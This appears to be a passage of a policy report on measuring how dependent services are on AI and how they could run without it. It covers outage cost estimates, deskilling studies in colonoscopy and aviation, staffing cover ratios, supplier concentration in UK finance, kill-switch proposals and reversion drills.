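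Suppose a food wholesaler uses AI to decide what to order. When the AI fails, staff place urgent orders by telephone, and the extra work and mistakes cost $10,000 an hour. Multiplying by the 8,760 hours in a year gives $87.6 million.

For the first three days, the warehouse still has stock and the loss stays at $240,000 a day. Then the stock runs out, shops start buying elsewhere, and the loss rises to $720,000 a day. Eventually the staff learn to order with spreadsheets, and the loss falls to $60,000 a day. The year's total depends on how soon they learn to do this.

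| Stage | Loss per day | Spreadsheets work from day 31 | Spreadsheets work from day 121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock lasts | $240,000 | 3 days: $0.72m | 3 days: $0.72m |
| Stock has run out | $720,000 | 27 days: $19.44m | 117 days: $84.24m |
| Staff order with spreadsheets | $60,000 | 335 days: $20.10m | 245 days: $14.70m |
| Whole year | | $40.26m | $99.66m |

Multiplying the hourly loss by the length of the outage gives more than double the true figure if the staff adapt within a month, and a figure 12% too low if they need four months. The loss in the first hour is the same in both cases. Some shops may also stay with their new suppliers after the AI returns, adding a loss that neither total includes.

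The satellite studies have the same problem on a national scale. Flytkjær and Sabri's estimate for seven days is only 5.4 times their estimate for one day, so multiplying the first day by seven would overstate the week by 30%. O'Connor and colleagues expected some daily losses to grow as an outage continued, because the clocks in telephone networks would drift further from the correct time. Their headline figure is a single daily amount, although they acknowledge that the first day would differ from the thirtieth. *Analyzing the Importance of the Global Positioning System Throughout the U.S. Economy*, from their institute, RTI International, adds that the effects would depend partly on how fast industries could return to older technology.

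Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate their annual total for chatbots by multiplying a monthly valuation by twelve, but they warn that people might want more than twelve times as much to go without AI for a year. A student, for example, can postpone some work for a month but not for a whole degree. The total could also be too high if people who expected to go without AI for a long time learned another way to do the work.

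### What AI adds and what its loss would take away

The benefit of a technology is how much better it is than the best alternative people could have had. The loss from an outage equals that benefit only if the alternative is available that day, because the loss is how much worse off people are with whatever they can use at the time.

Flytkjær and Sabri estimated that satellite navigation brings the UK benefits of £13.6 billion a year, or about £260 million a week, but that losing it for a week would cost 29 times that weekly benefit. If the signals never came back, industries would presumably build alternatives, and the loss would fall from about £1.1 billion a day towards £37 million, the average daily benefit. Neither estimate measures how quickly the loss would fall.

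Farming shows where part of the difference comes from. A skilled driver without satellite guidance overlaps each strip of a field with the next by about 30 centimetres, and guidance cuts this to 4 centimetres. Better cultivation with satellites is worth £10.1 million in an average week. But Flytkjær and Sabri thought a farmer who had relied on guidance for a decade would no longer drive as well as the skilled driver, so they assumed the overlap would be twice as wide and put the direct loss at £20.2 million. They had only experts' impressions of how quickly the skill fades, and no experiments.

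O'Connor and colleagues put the past benefit of GPS to US maritime industries at "negligible", because mariners already had other systems, including a network of radio beacons called Loran. The Loran signal was later switched off in favour of GPS. According to the news site ExecutiveGov (2019), the same study estimated that maritime industries would lose around $10 billion in an outage. RNTF, a group concerned with GPS backups, called the study's conclusions "seemingly contradictory". But they are consistent, because the study calculated the benefit as if Loran were still running and the loss as if it were gone.

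The bank that scrapped its rules engine is in the same position. Suppose its model catches $2 million more fraud each year than the old rules did. With the rules gone, switching the model off would shut down the bank's whole payments service. Studies of how much AI raises productivity measure benefits like the $2 million, so a government that relied on them could underestimate the cost of a withdrawal by a huge factor.

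The ratio of loss to benefit may therefore be a better warning than either figure alone. When it rises, the fallback is probably getting worse faster than the technology is improving. The survey of chatbot users can't provide this ratio because it produces only one valuation. That valuation rose from $98 to $124.50 between July 2025 and March 2026, perhaps because the models improved, but it would also rise if users became worse at managing without them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate doesn't account for gains or losses of expertise.

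### Who gains from a high estimate

An AI company benefits if it can persuade a regulator that a day without its product would cost billions, because the figure is both good advertising and a good argument against any order to switch the product off. Firms that sell backups also benefit from a large figure, while customers may want to understate it. Flytkjær and Sabri took their interviewees' answers at face value, and they warn that some interviewees may have been complacent or unwilling to admit a weakness. The problem could be worse with AI, because vendors hold most of the records of who uses their models and for what.

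Defenders of these estimates reply that ranges and published assumptions limit how far anyone can skew the results. O'Connor and colleagues valued the total benefit of GPS since the 1980s at $1.4 trillion, but gave a range of $903 billion to $1.8 trillion and recommended treating the figure as an order of magnitude. Published assumptions also let an outsider redo the calculation. Most of the £223.6 million farming loss that Flytkjær and Sabri estimated comes from an assumption that a week without satellites could cut a season's cereal crop by 13%, which seems high. Without the lost crop and its effect on food processing, the farming loss is only £20.2 million. But the national loss falls by less than 3%, so even someone who rejects the assumption can still accept the main result.

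The reply is weaker when a mistake affects every part of a model. Flytkjær and Sabri assume that existing backups will work as planned. Yet they also cite a 2011 finding by the Royal Academy of Engineering that backups for satellite signals are "often absent, inadequately exercised or inadequately maintained". If AI backups are in a similar state, a cost range calculated as if they worked could be far too low, even if it is narrow and honestly published.

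## Counting the people who could still do the work

For many services, the only backup for an AI system is people. An engineer can reinstall an old program in an afternoon, but an air traffic controller needs years of training. Some people therefore think that competent staff matter most in a full withdrawal of AI, and that governments should track how many there are and how well they work without it. A government with enough money could quickly buy computers, licences and office space, but it would still have to wait for specialists to be trained, and would wait longer if the people who could teach them had also left.

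This argument is strongest for jobs that take years to learn. If a shop assistant can learn to reorder stock by hand in a week, the number who know how to do it today hardly matters.

### Three measures

The cover ratio compares the work that present staff could do without AI with the work that arrives:

cover ratio = (number of staff × cases each can handle per day without AI) ÷ cases arriving per day.

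Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims a day and AI decides all of them. Its 50 clerks could each decide 60 claims a day by hand, or 3,000 in total, so the office's cover ratio is 30%. On the first day of a full withdrawal, 7,000 claims would join the backlog. Because AI was doing all the work, 30% is also the first point on the recovery curve.

The office knows how many clerks and claims it has, but its figure of 60 claims a day per clerk may be wrong. If that figure comes from records made before the AI arrived, and the clerks have since slowed to 45 claims a day, the true cover ratio is 22.5%. The office can find out only by switching the AI off and measuring how many claims the clerks process.

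The third measure, the pipeline, is the number of people entering training and junior posts. At 60 claims each, the office would need 167 clerks to cover all its work, 117 more than it has. If 20 new clerks qualify each year and five leave, closing the gap would take almost eight years. The pipeline can also give early warning of a shortage. An office with 170 clerks has a cover ratio above 100%, but if it has stopped recruiting, the ratio will fall below 100% as clerks retire.

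### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

Some of the best evidence on how well people work without AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible growths on the screen during the procedure. Researchers judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

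*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. Doctors still did many colonoscopies without AI after its introduction because a trial at the centres switched it on or off according to the date. The 19 endoscopists, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

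The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without exposure to AI, so something else that changed that winter may have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced AI, and busier doctors may have been more tired. The true rise may have been larger, because the study left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after that point. Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower.

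The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, so the doctors may have missed mainly the less dangerous growths. But advanced adenomas were too rare for a precise comparison.

A 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians had lost skill through AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues have since followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Across 5,013 colonoscopies, they measured how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This measure is less well tested than the adenoma detection rate.

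| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before AI. But for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows anything from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%. A fall to 23% would be nearly as large as the one in Poland, so the Norwegian result doesn't rule out a similar loss. The AI also hadn't helped the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much. The study took roughly a year and a half to reach its last phase, and the inexperienced doctors' ordinary learning over that time could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

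Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies tested doctors at different points in their use of AI. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they did their unaided colonoscopies, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Neither study found a lasting loss of skill. The evidence on whether lost skill returns has to be considered separately.

Endoscopists may also have shifted their attention to other tasks. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors with AI may spend less effort spotting growths and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do next. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills they would need when the AI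 is absent or wrong. This is a reasonable defence of using the AI, but a hospital that had to switch it off would still need its doctors to spot growths, whatever else they had become better at.

The letter also proposes that hospitals audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators. The Polish trial had a practical way to collect both. A timetable set when the AI was off, so doctors could not save easy patients for those days. In a reply published alongside the letter, three of the Polish researchers stressed that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

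Such an audit would work better for a whole department than for one doctor. If an endoscopist with a detection rate of about 28% does 100 colonoscopies before AI and 100 after, chance alone will typically move the rate by about six percentage points, as much as the fall in Poland. In Norway, three of the experienced doctors got worse and three got better, but with samples this small, these changes are weak evidence about any one of them.

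### Skills people lost and skills they never had

Airline pilots have used automation for much longer than doctors have used AI. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. Most still handled the aircraft well, even if they rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble with the mental work that automation normally does, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

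*The enrichment paradox*, which uses Casner's research to estimate how fast skills fade, reports that 38% of pilots failed basic tests of awareness. If this figure comes from the experiment with 16 pilots, it represents six people. The paper treats it as a 38% fall in average ability, on the grounds that nearly all the pilots could once do the tasks. But a pilot who narrowly fails a test has kept most of the skill, so average ability could have fallen by much less.

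Pilots have to learn these tasks to qualify, so those who failed had probably lost skills they once had. The experiment did not track whether the loss lasted. The choice of test also matters, because an airline that tested only how well its pilots handled the controls would have found little wrong.

For *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave some high-school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics, then took it away for an exam. According to *The enrichment paradox*, students with unrestricted access scored 17% lower than students who had never had it, after only four 90-minute sessions. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers did not show this harm.

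The students were new to the material and had little to forget, so the exam measured skills they had never acquired. An employer may only need to give practice to a pilot whose skills have faded, but someone who learned the job while AI did the hard parts may need the training that earlier recruits had.

Broad claims that AI is making people less capable often rely on evidence other than counts of people who could still do the work. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Destroy Future Industry?*, Terziyan, Gryshko and colleagues (2025) conclude that human cognitive skills are already declining. They cite an experiment in which deliberately wrong AI advice made radiologists much less accurate at reading mammograms. This shows that bad advice can mislead people, but not how well the radiologists would read mammograms with the AI switched off. They also cite surveys in which frequent AI users do worse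 on tests of critical thinking, which could equally mean that people who find such thinking difficult use AI more.

### Fewer beginners

Firms could stop training people to do a job without AI long before current staff forget how. Employment of young workers is the easiest sign of this to measure, because payroll records cover millions of people. *No Widespread Displacement*, an August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen to their research on US jobs, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

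Remote work is another possible explanation. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are desk jobs that people can do from home, and a firm may hire fewer beginners if it finds them hard to train remotely. In the first version of the research, in 2025, the economists excluded jobs suited to remote work and still found a decline, so remote work is unlikely to explain all of it.

A firm that hires no junior accountants will eventually run short of senior ones, whether AI or remote work put it off hiring. The cause therefore matters less to someone asking whether a service could run without AI in ten years than it does to an economist. But it does affect how long the shortage will last. If remote work is responsible, firms might start hiring beginners again once they call staff back to the office.

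The payroll figures may also overstate how many newcomers are learning to do the work themselves. They count a junior programmer who writes every line with AI the same as one who learned to program without it, and Bastani's study of students suggests that the first may have learned much less. A count of newcomers who regularly do the work without AI would be more useful, but payroll records don't contain that information.

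### The air traffic controllers

Few organisations publish enough about their staff for outsiders to estimate a cover ratio. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is an exception, because it reports how many air traffic controllers it has, needs and expects to train. These controllers still direct aircraft themselves, so the figures do not measure dependence on AI, but they do illustrate what can go wrong when an organisation counts competent people.

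In May 2026 the FAA cut its target for fully certified air traffic controllers to 12,563, from 14,633 in the previous year's plan (AIN, 2026). In a Hindustan Times column, Venkatesan attributes the cut to "efficiency and automation" and cites it as an example of institutions losing people who understand complicated systems.

According to the FAA's *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*, the agency changed how it calculates the number of controllers it must employ to keep enough on duty. The calculation includes an "availability factor" that allows for leave, training and other duties. The FAA lowered this factor from 2.14 to 1.87 after a review by the Transportation Research Board, part of the US National Academies. Applying the new factor to the old staffing target gives about 12,800, close to the new target. The FAA developed the old target with the controllers' union in 2023,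 as AVweb's *FAA Lowers Controller Staffing Target* explains, but the union had no part in the new plan.

The FAA is relying mainly on software for scheduling shifts here, not on AI that directs aircraft. In 2025 controllers spent an average of 4.01 hours of each eight-hour shift managing traffic, down from 4.68 in 2008. The FAA thinks better scheduling could raise this above five hours. It does not yet have the software, and managers still draw up schedules by hand. The Spokesman-Review's *FAA cuts target for air traffic control staffing* reports that the agency bought a scheduling package in 2012 but has been unable to use it.

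About 11,000 certified controllers were at work in April 2026. That was 75% of the old target and 88% of the new one, so the new target halved the apparent shortage without adding any controllers. The FAA may be right that the old target was too high. But if a regulator used such a percentage to decide whether a service could run without AI, the operator could raise the percentage by assuming that its tools will save labour. In a cover ratio, the number of staff required must therefore be the number the service would need with the AI switched off.

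The FAA's figures also show how long it can take to train competent people. The agency hired 2,235 trainees in the 2026 fiscal year (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Reports Record Controller Trainee Hiring*), but it expected 743 people to drop out of its academy that year. Trainees who pass can need another two or three years before full certification, according to PolitiFact. The FAA plans 6,900 hires over three years but expects them to raise the number of certified controllers by only about 620, from 10,694 to 11,312, because others will leave and many of the recruits will still be in training. The agency also blames a later drop in its workforce on hiring 1,362 fewer people than planned between 2013 and 2015.

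National totals can also hide local shortages. In September 2025 the centre that handles approaches to New York's airports had 112 certified controllers against a target of 160, while the tower at Akron-Canton in Ohio had 19 against a target of 15. Moving controllers from Ohio to New York would not help immediately, because controllers have to train again for each new facility. About 1,000 previously certified controllers were retraining in April 2026.

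The FAA is adopting a measure that is closer to a cover ratio than a simple headcount is. Its "controller equivalent workforce" counts each trainee as a fraction of a certified controller, because trainees can already do some of the work. An organisation that uses AI could count its staff in a similar way, giving less weight to people who have never done the job without AI. The weights would be guesses unless they were based on tests of how well people do the job unaided.

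### What the counts miss

Even a cover ratio based on good tests can miss the loss of knowledge that was spread across several people. Suppose every caseworker in a benefits office can decide a claim correctly by hand. Before the AI arrived, one supervisor sorted the urgent claims from the rest, and another knew whom to call at the tax office when a record was missing. Both have since left. Every caseworker would get full marks when tested alone, but the office would struggle on its first day without AI. This problem would show up only if the whole office worked together without AI, as in a reversion drill.

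In the Hindustan Times, Venkatesan suggests that before any layoffs, managers should be able to name the person who would fix each system at three in the morning. He argues that the engineer who knows why a system was built a certain way is essential when it breaks, but rarely writes that knowledge down. His check takes little effort and would reveal a system that nobody understands. It would be less useful for a system whose parts belong to several companies, because the person who could fix it may work for another firm.

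The cover ratio can also mislead when people never did the work. A bank might screen five million card payments a day with AI and employ 100 analysts who can each check 200. Its cover ratio is 0.4%, but the analysts covered no more than that before the bank had AI, because a rules engine screened the payments. Full cover would take 25,000 analysts, so hiring would not solve the problem. Whether the old rules still work matters far more for this bank.

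Demand may also grow because AI makes a service cheaper. If the benefits office had only 4,000 claims a day before it adopted AI, its 50 clerks could have covered 75% of them. When claims rose to 10,000, the cover ratio would have fallen to 30% without any clerk leaving or forgetting anything. Whether this is a real loss of ability depends on the extra 6,000 claims. If they come from people who used to give up on a difficult form and now rely on the money, the office can't simply turn them away. If most are automatic rechecks of claims already in payment, staff could postpone them for months. The office could calculate one cover ratio for all its present work and another for the work it couldn't postpone.

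## Counting the alternative providers

The bank that screens five million card payments a day would need 25,000 analysts to do the work by hand, so if its AI supplier failed and its old rules no longer worked, it would have to find another supplier. Many financial regulators therefore see reliance on a few suppliers as the clearest sign that firms cannot easily undo their dependence. A firm that can switch suppliers in a day loses far less from a failure than one that needs six months.

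Suppose 100 banks choose the same AI supplier because its model is the most accurate, and each has a backup plan to move to a second supplier within a month. But the second supplier can take on only ten banks a month, so if all 100 have to move at once, the last will wait ten months. No bank could discover this from its own contracts, because it doesn't know which suppliers the other 99 use. Shelby argues that only an authority with a view of the whole sector can assess this kind of shared weakness. Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), similarly warns in the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) that when thousands of firms use the same providers, "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system".

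A shared supplier can also cause trouble while its service is running. The Bank of England's AI Consortium brings together people from banks, technology companies and universities to advise on AI in finance. Its February minutes (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026) record members' concern that vendors change their models at short notice and that firms have little control over this. If an update made a fraud model miss a new kind of theft, all 100 banks would start missing it in the same week. According to the June minutes, such errors might come to light only when somebody compares results across firms. The banks would then all want to withdraw the model at once, so the alternative providers would be at their most crowded.

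### The concentration index

Economists often summarise how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

A single supplier with the whole market gives 100² = 10,000, the highest possible value. Three suppliers with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% give 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. Five equal suppliers give 5 × 20² = 2,000. Squaring the shares gives large suppliers extra weight, so a market with one very large supplier and twenty tiny ones still has a high index. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce the same index, which is about 2.6 for the market with three suppliers.

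Now suppose the five equal suppliers all run their models on two cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet. Three suppliers use one cloud and two use the other, so the clouds have shares of 60% and 40% and an index of 3,600 + 1,600 = 5,200. A failure of the larger cloud would interrupt 60% of the work, while an assessment that looked only at the models would put the worst single failure at 20%.

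Each layer of the AI supply chain needs its own count of alternative providers. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, distinguishes five layers in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025): chips, cloud computing, training data, models, and applications. It considers chips the most concentrated layer but gives no market shares.

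A failure would also take effect at a different speed in each layer. A cloud outage can stop a bank's AI within minutes. If a chip maker stopped selling, cloud companies could keep running the chips they already had, and the shortage would grow over months as chips broke and demand rose.

Concentration in applications varies by use, so a single index for all of them would mean little. A bank may find a dozen products for answering customers' questions but only two for detecting a particular kind of fraud. A long list of products can also overstate the bank's alternatives, because it might switch products and still depend on the same model.

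The layers are also becoming harder to separate. The Financial Stability Board reports that large technology companies increasingly combine chips, cloud services and models, and may set prices or conditions that discourage customers from using another company's technology. A bank that buys both its model and its computing from one company would probably have to replace them together.

### What the UK figures show

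The best published shares come from the survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the FCA. Firms name their providers, and the survey results include the share of reported relationships that involve the three largest. The table combines the Bank of England results for 2024 with those that Lewis Silkin reports for 2026. The last column shows the lowest and highest index values consistent with the 2026 shares.

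| Layer | Three largest, 2024 | Three largest, 2026 | Possible index, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and computing | 73% | 79% | about 2,080 to 6,240 |
| Models | 44% | 54% | about 970 to 2,920 |

The index is lowest if the three largest providers are equal and all the others are tiny, and highest if one of the three has almost all of their combined share. Cloud computing probably has the higher index, but these percentages alone cannot prove it because the ranges overlap. The regulators have the firms' answers, so they could settle this by publishing the index.

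Concentration among model providers seems to have been rising for some time. In 2022, the three largest accounted for only 18% of the providers that firms named. But some of the increase may come from changes in the surveys. Different firms answered each one, and the 2026 figure covers models that firms reach through an API, a connection from their own software to a model on the provider's computers.

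Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems in the 2026 survey and 53% of those that firms rated as highly material. Many firms rated their cloud provider as highly critical and difficult to replace, but only a minority had tested their plans for leaving a provider.

Counting relationships can also understate dependence on one supplier. Suppose 100 banks use only supplier A, which gives an index of 10,000. Their regulator asks them to diversify, so each signs a contract with supplier B but sends it no work. Half of the relationships are now with B and the index falls to 5,000, although A still does all the work. Weighting each relationship by the work it carries would prevent this, but firms would have to report much more.

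Even accurate shares don't show whether customers could switch suppliers. Suppose suppliers A and B each handle half of all the banks' work. In one case, half the banks have tied their systems closely to A and the rest have tied theirs to B. In another, every bank uses both and can move its work between them. The index is 5,000 in both cases, but if A fails, only the banks in the second case can recover quickly, and only if B has enough spare capacity to double its output.

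### What regulators collect

The FSB recommends several indicators that measure this ability to switch more directly. Its indicators of substitutability include the estimated cost and time of changing supplier and the number of competitive suppliers in each layer. It also suggests comparing the cost and performance of widely used AI services, since a rival that makes twice as many mistakes may not be an adequate alternative. To measure concentration, it suggests counting the critical services that depend on one supplier or on a group of closely connected suppliers.

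Of these, the time needed to switch is the most informative about the recovery curve, but it is easy to get wrong. A firm that has never changed supplier has to guess, and it may assume that the new supplier will have the capacity to take it on.

Few authorities collect this information. The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Many asked firms about using outside AI suppliers, but the FSB found little evidence that any had examined in depth whether those suppliers were replaceable. Fewer than half collected data on AI every year, and none more often. Definitions also differed. For example, when a bank adapts a supplier's model, some firms count it as the supplier's and others as their own.

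The EU has a more systematic source in the registers required by its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. Financial firms must record their contracts with technology suppliers in these registers. Shelby notes that an AI system supporting a financial service counts as technology under the act, so the supplier rules cover it too. An authority that combines many firms' registers can see which suppliers appear in most of them. The authority can still miss a dependence several contracts away, such as a software vendor whose own contractor relies on a particular model. The act also provides for EU authorities to oversee the suppliers they consider critical.

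The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties", which grew out of worries about cloud computing. In 2021 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded that reliance on a few cloud and other critical providers could threaten financial stability unless regulators oversaw them more directly (HM Treasury, 2024). Parliament gave the Treasury the power to designate such providers in 2023, but the Treasury took three years to use it. In April 2026 Meg Hillier, who chairs Parliament's Treasury Committee, complained that the powers were "sitting unused" (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

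The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, each through a UK or European subsidiary. According to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, regulators can now require these companies to test how they would cope with serious disruptions and to report incidents in stages to regulators and affected firms. Regulators can also order an independent review.

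None of the four is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. In January, the Treasury Committee had recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI providers as well as the cloud companies by the end of 2026 (Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). The UK government may add any number of companies under the law. But the regime at first covered the layer of the industry where regulators had worried longest about concentration, while the model layer seems to have been concentrating faster.

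Oversight may make a supplier less likely to fail, but it doesn't create an alternative. After cloud outages at Microsoft and Google in autumn 2026, the Bank of England again said that financial institutions should avoid relying on a single provider of critical software (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). A Bank of England expert panel expects the use of AI to spread faster than suppliers become replaceable (Börsen-Zeitung, *Bank of England*). The panel also warns that dependence on a few suppliers could matter more for resilience as firms use more AI, partly because firms rely on supplier-managed services and because computing power and skilled people are scarce.

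The technology industry also favours more choice. Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026) describes a paper by the trade association techUK on how greater competition in AI and cloud computing could help financial services grow. But the Financial Stability Board warns that a firm with too many providers may find its systems complicated and difficult to manage.

### More suppliers mean more to switch off

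More suppliers almost always help in a provider exit, but they make a full withdrawal of AI harder to order and enforce, because the government has to reach more companies and any company that keeps operating can replace the ones that stop.

Suppose a government orders all five of the equal suppliers in the earlier example to stop. Four obey, but the fifth, based in another country, does not. AI use falls by 80% at first. If the fifth supplier can triple its capacity within a month and customers are free to move to it, AI use recovers to 60% of its original level. If there had been only one supplier and it had obeyed, AI use would have ended that day.

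The June 2026 order to Anthropic followed this pattern on a small scale. Other companies' models stayed available, so many customers lost only one provider.

A low concentration index can thus mean that a service is more likely to survive a provider's withdrawal but harder to shut down deliberately. Concentration can also differ between layers. A government that could not persuade five model suppliers to stop might instead order the two cloud companies to switch off the computers that run the models. The cloud index of 5,200 makes such an order easier to enforce, though it also means the service is at greater risk of interruption.

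Some proposed laws target different layers. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US in July 2026, would make developers throttle, suspend or shut down AI systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage (ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*). A British MP's proposed amendment would let the government order the shutdown of a compromised AI system, or of a data centre running one, according to a 2026 Mondaq article about kill switches. The British approach would depend less on the number of model suppliers, though shutting down a data centre could also interrupt services unrelated to AI.

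This advantage of concentration applies only to the technical and legal abilities to stop AI. If all hospitals used one supplier's model to decide which patients to see first, a minister could stop it with a single order, but the hospitals would still need people or simpler software to take over. Concentration could also make the minister less willing to act, because one order would affect every hospital. With five suppliers, a fault in one model would affect a fifth of the hospitals, and they could move to another supplier while engineers investigated.

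Having more alternative providers can also weaken the ability to do without AI. If a bank's official fallback is a second AI supplier, the bank has less reason to pay for trained analysts or keep its old rules up to date. It could improve its concentration figure by diversifying at a regulator's request, yet see its cover ratio fall in the same year because it lost its last way of working without AI.

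### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models sharpen the conflict. Their developers publish the numerical settings a model learned in training, so a firm can download a copy and run it on its own computers. A bank with its own copy can keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt or changes its prices. The Financial Stability Board expects these models to reduce dependence on particular suppliers. In July 2025, six of the 25 highest-ranked language models on LMArena, a public leaderboard, had open licences, and they came from four developers.

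Use of a model can also continue after its developer has decided that it is unsafe. An article on Mondaq points out that nearly all AI currently runs in outside companies' data centres, so disconnecting customers or shutting down the data centre works well as a kill switch. Disabling a copy on a firm's own premises requires remote access to the firm's computer and a shutdown mechanism that the user has not disabled. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI is already on phones and laptops as well as in data centres. "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down," she said.

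Users who wanted to comply might also struggle. ITPro cites a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, in which 79% had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security software and benefits from concern about this, but a national shutdown would face delays even if the true figure were much lower.

Open models are also awkward to include in a concentration index, because the right figure depends on the risk being measured. If 100 banks each run a copy of the same model on their own computers, no supplier's outage can stop them all. It therefore makes sense to count each bank as its own supplier when measuring the risk of outages, which gives an index of 100. But the copies share any flaw that the model had when the banks downloaded it. Counting the model's developer as the only supplier makes more sense for that risk, and gives 10,000.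 For shared errors, the FSB proposes counting how many institutions use each widely used model.

A ban would be easier to enforce in finance than elsewhere. Regulators already know which banks and insurers they supervise, and could order them to stop using AI regardless of who supplied it. A bank that refused would risk its licence. A small company that runs a downloaded model on an office computer is much harder to find and has no comparable licence that a regulator could revoke.

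### Continuity of service

Regulators can reply that making AI easy to stop is not their job. The FCA says the UK regime is meant to keep the critical services that designated companies provide to finance resilient, and that its oversight goes no further. Banking rules exist so that people can make payments and reach their savings. For that purpose, having more suppliers is an improvement as long as firms can manage them, and the measure involves no conflict.

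This is a good defence of using the index in banking supervision. It is also somewhat persuasive for people worried about dangerous AI, because a government is more likely to need to withdraw one faulty model than all AI at once. With good alternatives available, the government could do this without waiting for proof of serious harm, because a mistaken withdrawal would do little damage.

A regulator's report that concentration among AI providers has fallen does not show that a service could run without AI. Shutdown has come up separately, at the June meeting of the AI Consortium, which advises the regulators. One member suggested kill switches for AI agents that act for consumers, in case the agents caused many customers to behave the same way during a crisis (Bank of England).

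A government interested in full withdrawal could use the same supplier data to count the organisations that would have to obey before AI stopped in a given service. In the example with five models on two clouds, the count is five if the government gives the order to the model suppliers and two if it gives it to the clouds. If 100 banks also kept their own copies of an open model, the government would have to reach those banks too. The FSB's proposed measure of exposure to AI services in particular countries would help, because five suppliers under one government's authority are easier to stop than two under rival governments.

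## Testing whether institutions can go back to manual operation

A reversion drill tests whether everything a service needs to run without AI works together, while each of the other indicators measures only one of those things. A hospital could have a low AI share, enough trained staff and contracts with three AI suppliers, yet struggle on its first day without AI because nobody can find the paper forms and two departments each think the other is sorting the urgent cases. Some people therefore argue that only a drill can show whether a service can run without AI.

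In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. Airlines struggled to recover because too few employees were on site to restart the machines by hand, according to TechTarget's *People-centered business continuity is critical in the age of AI*. Counting the employees who knew how to restart a computer would not have revealed this shortage.

### Shelby's framework

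Shelby gives the fullest version of this view, in a framework that builds on rules UK financial regulators already apply. Under those rules, a firm identifies its important business services, sets an impact tolerance for each, and shows that it can stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. Shelby adds AI to this process in five steps:

1. The firm lists every AI component that each important service relies on, including AI inside products it has bought.
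2. It grades each component by criticality, meaning how badly its loss would damage the service, and by substitutability.
3. It extends the impact tolerance to cover wrong answers as well as interruptions.
4. It prepares a fallback for every component above the lowest tier, and exercises it.
5. It adds up its dependence on each supplier across all its services.

The third step matters because a model can keep answering on time while its answers get worse. Shelby describes a lender that starts serving a new kind of customer. Its credit model still scores every application promptly, but its scores for the new customers are increasingly wrong. This failure would not breach a tolerance measured in hours of downtime, so the lender has to decide in advance how many wrong scores it will accept before it stops using the model.

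The grades from the second step form a matrix with four tiers.

| Tier | AI component | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Critical and irreducible | Get assurances from the supplier, plan an exit, tell the board, and try to make the component replaceable |
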